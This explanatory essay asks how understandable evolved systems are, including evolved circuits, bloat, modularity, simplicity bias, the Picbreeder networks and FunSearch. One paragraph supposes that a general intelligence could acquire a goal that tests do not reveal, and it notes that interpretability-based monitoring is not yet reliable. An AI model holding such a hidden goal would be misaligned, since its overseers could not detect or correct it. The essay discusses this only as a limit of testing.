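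Yet two of the three explanations succeeded well enough to predict new results. The law, as Braitenberg stated it, concerns someone who has to guess a mechanism from its behaviour, but these researchers could also look inside, disable parts and watch what happened. They had more complete access to their systems than most biologists have to an animal. Thompson and Crutchfield's group could also examine ancestors, which helps because a mechanism is often easier to see before evolution has refined it.

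The law also compares analysis with invention, and evolutionary search isn't quite either. Braitenberg knew why his cart attacked lamps because he had chosen to cross the wires. LibreTexts' *The Roots of Forward Engineering* traces the hope of understanding things by building them to the eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico, who argued that people can understand only what they have made. Thompson made his circuit by setting up the search that produced it, which told him very little about how it worked. He had to analyse it much as a stranger would, although he had better records.

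### What it costs not to know

An engineer who doesn't understand how an evolved circuit works usually has to repair it by evolving it again, rather than by working out which part to change. When Thompson moved his population of circuits to a new part of the chip, another 100 generations restored perfect performance. At his usual rate, that would have taken about seven hours. The repair required a working fitness score and time to search.

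In the generation-17 ancestor of the checkerboard rule, a boundary that should have stood still drifted to the right, which gave black regions an unfair advantage. Evolution stopped the drift one generation later, and the success rate rose from 59.5% to 69.1%. Someone with the particle list could have identified the fault and known what to look for in a better rule.

Not knowing how a system works also makes it hard to predict what it will do outside its tests. Beer's agent avoids nearly all diamonds 42 units wide but catches many that are about 50 units wide. A user who had seen only the first result might expect the agent to avoid wider diamonds even more reliably. Beer could predict the catches because he knew why the agent stopped moving.

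Someone who can't understand a system can't inspect it for hidden faults. Thompson and Layzell pointed out that even a simple circuit can work normally for a long time and then suddenly and permanently change its behaviour, a change that a half-second test would miss. Their partial explanation of the tone circuit removed most of this worry. Every pulse resets the circuit to the same logical state, so a fault is very unlikely to build up over many pulses. They established this without knowing how the circuit recorded a pulse's length.

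In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose program for judging mortgage applications rejects black applicants, although nobody gave it information about race. They write that finding out why may be nearly impossible if the program is a complicated neural network or was produced by a genetic algorithm. If the program used a more transparent method, such as a decision tree, an auditor might discover that it uses addresses as a substitute for race.

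Testing is still enough for many purposes. A sorting network that passes all 65,536 tests is correct even if nobody understands how it works. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that evolution would favour circuits that work under all those conditions. He and Layzell also suggested surrounding an evolved circuit with a simpler mechanism that detects failures and resets the circuit. If a system passes 10,000 independent trials without failing, a user can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000.

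But that figure applies only to conditions like those in the trials. It is most useful for a circuit with one job in a known environment, and least useful for a general intelligence, which would face situations nobody had listed and might have acquired a goal the tests did not reveal. Large networks trained by gradient descent are also hard to inspect. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (December 2026) reported that the company's researchers were shifting from complete explanations, which had proved difficult, towards tools such as those that translate a network's internal activity into text. Lindsey wrote that these tools already support the company's monitoring but aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

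## What makes evolved systems simpler or easier to read

Some searches have produced much tidier systems than Koza's formula or Thompson's circuit, which suggests that much of the mess comes from how people set up the search.

"Tidier" can mean that a system has a short description, that its parts can be studied separately, or that a person can follow an explanation of how it works. A system can have one of these properties without the others. For example, the rule for the best-understood cellular automaton fits in 128 bits, but nobody could make sense of it until researchers found the moving particles.

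### Why evolved programs grow

Evolved programs tend to fill up with code that does nothing, a problem called bloat. For example, the program `y + 0 × (...)` returns y whatever is inside the brackets.

Such code accumulates partly because far more long expressions than short ones could fill the brackets. A search that moves randomly among programs with equal scores therefore tends to end up with longer ones.

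Useless code can also protect working code from harmful changes. Suppose two programs each have 20 working parts, and one of them also has 80 parts that do nothing. If every child gets one random change, that change always hits a working part in the short program, but only 20% of the time in the long one. Most changes to working parts do harm, so more of the long program's children are as good as their parent. The extra 80 parts give no protection if the search instead gives each part the same fixed chance of changing, regardless of the program's length.

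The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for size:

```
adjusted score = score − c × length
```

Suppose the task is to sort 200 points, and the score is the number a program gets right:

| | Points right | Parts | Adjusted score, c = 0.1 | Adjusted score, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short program | 120 | 20 | 118 | 100 |
| Long program | 190 | 150 | 175 | 40 |

If c is above about 0.54, the search keeps the short program and discards the better one. To choose c well, the designer needs to know roughly how long a good solution has to be, and usually doesn't.

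According to *Out of Control*, Koza got simple but mediocre programs when he penalised size from the start. He had some evidence that it was better to find a working program first and then pare it down. This makes sense, because in the early generations a program that always gives the same answer can get half the points right with a single part, while longer programs need time to become good enough to justify their length. Koza also thought people overrated brevity, which he called a "human esthetic". Natural evolution doesn't always produce brevity either. For example, the circuit in the crayfish's tail that triggers its escape flip has loops that look superfluous.

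A size penalty shortens the description, but what remains can still be baffling, like the 32 essential cells of Thompson's circuit.

### Goals that change, and connections that cost something

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits with four inputs, switching between two goals every 20 generations. One goal was to output 1 if exactly one of the first two inputs was 1 and exactly one of the last two was 1. The other goal replaced "and" with "or", so both required the same two comparisons.

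A circuit that makes each comparison in a separate part can adapt to the new goal by changing how it combines the two answers, whereas one that mixes all four inputs throughout may need changes in many places. Kashtan and Alon concluded that switching goals leads the population to a region where the peaks for both goals lie close together, and that the circuits there are modular, made of clusters with few connections between them. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, found the same effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Changing the goal can also make evolution much faster.

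But changing the goal doesn't always produce separate parts. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* alternated targets in a model of hosts and parasites, and modularity didn't increase under any combination of settings. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* reports that modular goals produce modular structure when mutations multiply the strength of a connection by a random number, but not when they add one. Multiplying a strength of 0.01 by 1.5 gives 0.015, so a weak connection stays weak and the parts it joins stay nearly separate. Adding 0.5 gives 0.51, which makes the connection strong.

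Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved networks with separate parts without changing the goal. The task was to detect whether the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image both contained one of certain patterns. In one version of the experiment, selection depended only on the share of correct answers across all 256 possible images. In the other, it sometimes also favoured networks with fewer and shorter connections. Each version had 50 runs of 25,000 generations.

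| | Correct answers only | Correct answers and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (median) | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate clusters | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a node that perfectly answers each half | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt when "both halves" became "either half" | 3 for the costed networks, 65 for the others | |

The modularity measure compares the number of connections inside clusters with the number expected by chance. Clune and colleagues found that networks with perfect scores can be modular or non-modular, so selecting only for correct answers doesn't favour either. But the perfect networks with the smallest penalty for connections are modular, so adding that penalty favours modularity. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that the same penalty also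 leads to clusters arranged in a hierarchy.

This method requires less knowledge of the problem than changing the goal does. Kashtan and Alon had to choose goals with shared parts, while Clune and colleagues only had to penalize connections. The effect persisted even when they shuffled the pixels' positions, so that connection lengths no longer indicated which inputs belonged together.

Separate clusters make a network easier to study, but identifying them doesn't show what each one does. Clune and colleagues also tried a task that couldn't be divided into independent parts, which was to detect whether any four of the eight pixels were black. The connection cost increased modularity there too, though by less. The clusters in those networks therefore didn't correspond to independent parts of the task.

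### Why simple shapes turn up so often

Size penalties and connection costs work through selection, but Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) argue in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* that random variation favours simple forms even before selection acts. They start with monkeys at typewriters. If a typewriter has M keys, the chance of typing any particular sequence of 1,000 digits is 1 in M^1000, however regular the sequence is. But if a computer runs whatever the monkeys type, they can produce a repeating 01 sequence of 1,000 digits by typing the 21-character program `print "01" 500 times;`, and the chance of typing that program is 1 in M^21.

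A genotype is also a set of instructions, so forms with short instructions should appear more often. Johnston and colleagues express this as a limit:

```
P(p) ≤ 2^(−a × K(p) − b)
```

P(p) is the probability that a random genotype produces the form p, and K(p) is the approximate length of the shortest description of p. The constants a and b depend on the encoding but not on p. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the maximum possible value of P(p).

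One test of the idea used simulated square tiles that stick together, and gave every shape made of 16 tiles the same top score. Of the 13,079,255 such shapes, only 17 look the same after a quarter turn, yet those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that evolved. Selection can't explain this, because all the 16-tile shapes scored the same. Real protein complexes and natural RNA molecules show a similar bias. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) also found it in biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins's program draws, but warns that clear evidence from the development of real organisms will be harder to get.

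The formula gives only an upper limit, so some simple forms can be rare. It also depends on the encoding. For instance, if each shape had exactly one genotype, all shapes would be equally likely.

Johnston and colleagues measured the simplicity of the finished shape, not of the instructions for making it, so their result is consistent with evolved systems often being tangled. A symmetrical shape is common because it fixes only a small part of the genotype. The rest is free to vary and can fill up with useless code, so a simple shape can have very messy instructions. If a task requires complicated behaviour, most of the simple candidates that variation produces will fail.

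### Two networks that draw the same skull

Picbreeder, the website where people bred images, allows an unusually direct comparison of evolution with gradient descent. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose one or more as parents of the next set, with no set target beyond what interested them. A small neural network drew each image by taking a point's position and returning its colour. The site used a version of NEAT, so the networks began small.

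Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, took a Picbreeder network that drew a skull. They gave a second network the same layout but random connection strengths, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two images look identical.

The networks are very different inside. Each node has an activity level at every point in the image, so Kumar and colleagues could display each node's activity as a picture. In the bred network, these pictures became symmetrical early on, and some matched features such as the eyes or the mouth. In the trained network, they were disorderly, and symmetry appeared only in the final output.

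The researchers then raised and lowered the strength of one connection at a time and redrew the skull at each setting. In the bred network, one connection opened and closed the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a connection distorted the image in ways that didn't correspond to any feature.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one regularity in several unconnected places, such as the left and right sides of the face. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. For example, changing a person's hair colour in an image also changes the leaves behind them. The opposite is a "unified factored representation", in which the network handles each regularity once and keeps independent features apart.

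The evidence comes from only three images, the skull, a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and colleagues chose which connections to show, though they also published the complete set. They think large language models may have the same defect, but their evidence is indirect. GPT-3, for example, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, which could mean either that it was better organised internally or that it had seen more examples.

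### Was it evolution, or the route?

Evolution may not be the reason the skull network is tidy. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks towards fixed Picbreeder images, without people choosing along the way. These networks had significantly more nodes and connections than the originals. This suggests that the path a search takes to an image matters more than whether the search uses evolution or gradient descent.

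Among the Picbreeder skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared long before anything like a face, so later features could build on it. Picbreeder's visitors may have unknowingly rewarded this good starting point through their taste in images. In *A Gaze-Driven Evolutionary Algorithm to Study Aesthetic Evaluation of Visual Symmetry*, participants bred patterns by choosing the ones they liked, and all but one participant pushed the population towards symmetry.

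Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, replaced the visitors with AI models that can see images. The models' images clearly differed from the human ones and, in the researchers' judgement, were less evocative and diverse. In one example, human choices led from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while the models moved in smaller steps. Earle and colleagues didn't try to reproduce the networks' tidy internal structure, so the experiment doesn't show whether that tidiness depended on human taste.

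Gradient descent can produce tidier networks too. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues, who were not part of the original team, repeatedly removed nodes that behaved almost like others in the same layer, then retrained the rest. This cut one network from 5,477 connections to 343, and its remaining nodes showed much clearer symmetry. Standard pruning methods didn't have this effect when they cut the network to the same size. The number of layers also mattered, and the best number differed from image to image.

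Do and colleagues measured tidiness by changing each connection slightly and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. Their score is the share of connections for which it did. This is a useful check on hand-picked examples, but a connection with almost no effect on the image would also pass, so a high score doesn't guarantee that anyone can say what each connection does.

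In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a reward for order. While one network learned its task, a second learned to compress the first one's internal activity, and the first scored better when that activity was easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw the butterfly had visibly more regular insides. On a problem in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, a language-model-style network learned the general rule in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps. The original comparison, which two of the four researchers (Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley) had also worked on, had hinted that an open-ended search might be necessary, but the new results suggest it isn't.

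In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026), the same two researchers tested whether the difference matters in practice. They retrained skull networks on only part of the picture, first to open the mouth and then to close it. After 30 rounds, the rest of the picture was still intact in the bred network but badly degraded in the gradient-trained one. The bred network lost its advantage when the change didn't suit its organisation, such as an X painted across one side of the face. It also forgot more when the researchers gave it spare nodes, even though these didn't change the picture at first. So a tidy network can be easier to modify as well as to read, but some kinds of training make it less tidy.

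### A program that taught mathematicians something

FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, produced readable results more directly, by evolving short pieces of ordinary source code. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points that contains no line. Each point is a list of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, at every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. With two digits there are nine points, and the largest set without a line has four, for example 00, 01, 10 and 11.

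With eight digits there are 6,561 points, so there are far too many possible sets to check them all. The researchers wrote a simple program that starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch evolved only the function that assigns priorities. It found a set of 512 points, and the previous record was 496.

The program showed how to build the 512-point set, although a list of the points would have been enough to claim the record. A point's priority depended partly on whether the same digit appeared at equal distances from the two ends of its list of digits. This led the researchers to think in terms of reflections, and they simplified the code by hand into an explicit construction. They say this gave them "a degree of understanding" of the set, but it didn't establish whether a larger one exists.

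Reading a second program was even more useful. As n grows, the size of the largest set grows roughly like C^n, and mathematicians want to know C. FunSearch raised the proven lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184 by finding a related kind of set with 12 coordinates. The researchers noticed that the program treated the coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within any group left the set unchanged, although nobody had asked for this symmetry. They then searched only among sets with this symmetry, which made much larger sets feasible. This raised the bound to 2.2202, so most of the improvement came after people had read the program.

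Several things made these programs readable. The language model had learned to code from programs written by people, the researchers already understood the fixed part of the program, and FunSearch favoured shorter programs when selecting parents. Mathematicians could also describe what they found in the existing vocabulary of symmetries and reflections. Thompson had none of these advantages with his circuit.

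### When the code gets longer

It is less clear whether evolved code stays readable at the length of AlphaEvolve's programs. A reader may understand each line and still not see why the lines work together, as Hillis found with his much shorter sorting networks.

In *MadEvolve*, Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026) evolved algorithms for three problems in cosmology, including reconstructing the early state of the universe from later observations. They call the results "humanly interpretable" and prefer algorithms with few adjustable parameters, whose meanings the system records. They argue that a scientist can inspect a successful algorithm, judge how far to trust it and perhaps build on its ideas, which would be much harder with a neural network that has millions of parameters.

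But their system also has a language model write a report on each result. The model traces the algorithm's ancestors, compares the new code with the original and suggests physical reasons for the improvement. These reports are convenient and may become necessary as programs grow. With FunSearch, though, mathematicians worked out the symmetry themselves and then checked that the set had it. A scientist who reads only the report gets a plausible explanation of why the code works, which may be wrong even if the code scores well. She would have to test the explanation's predictions, as Beer did with his account of the circle-catching agent.
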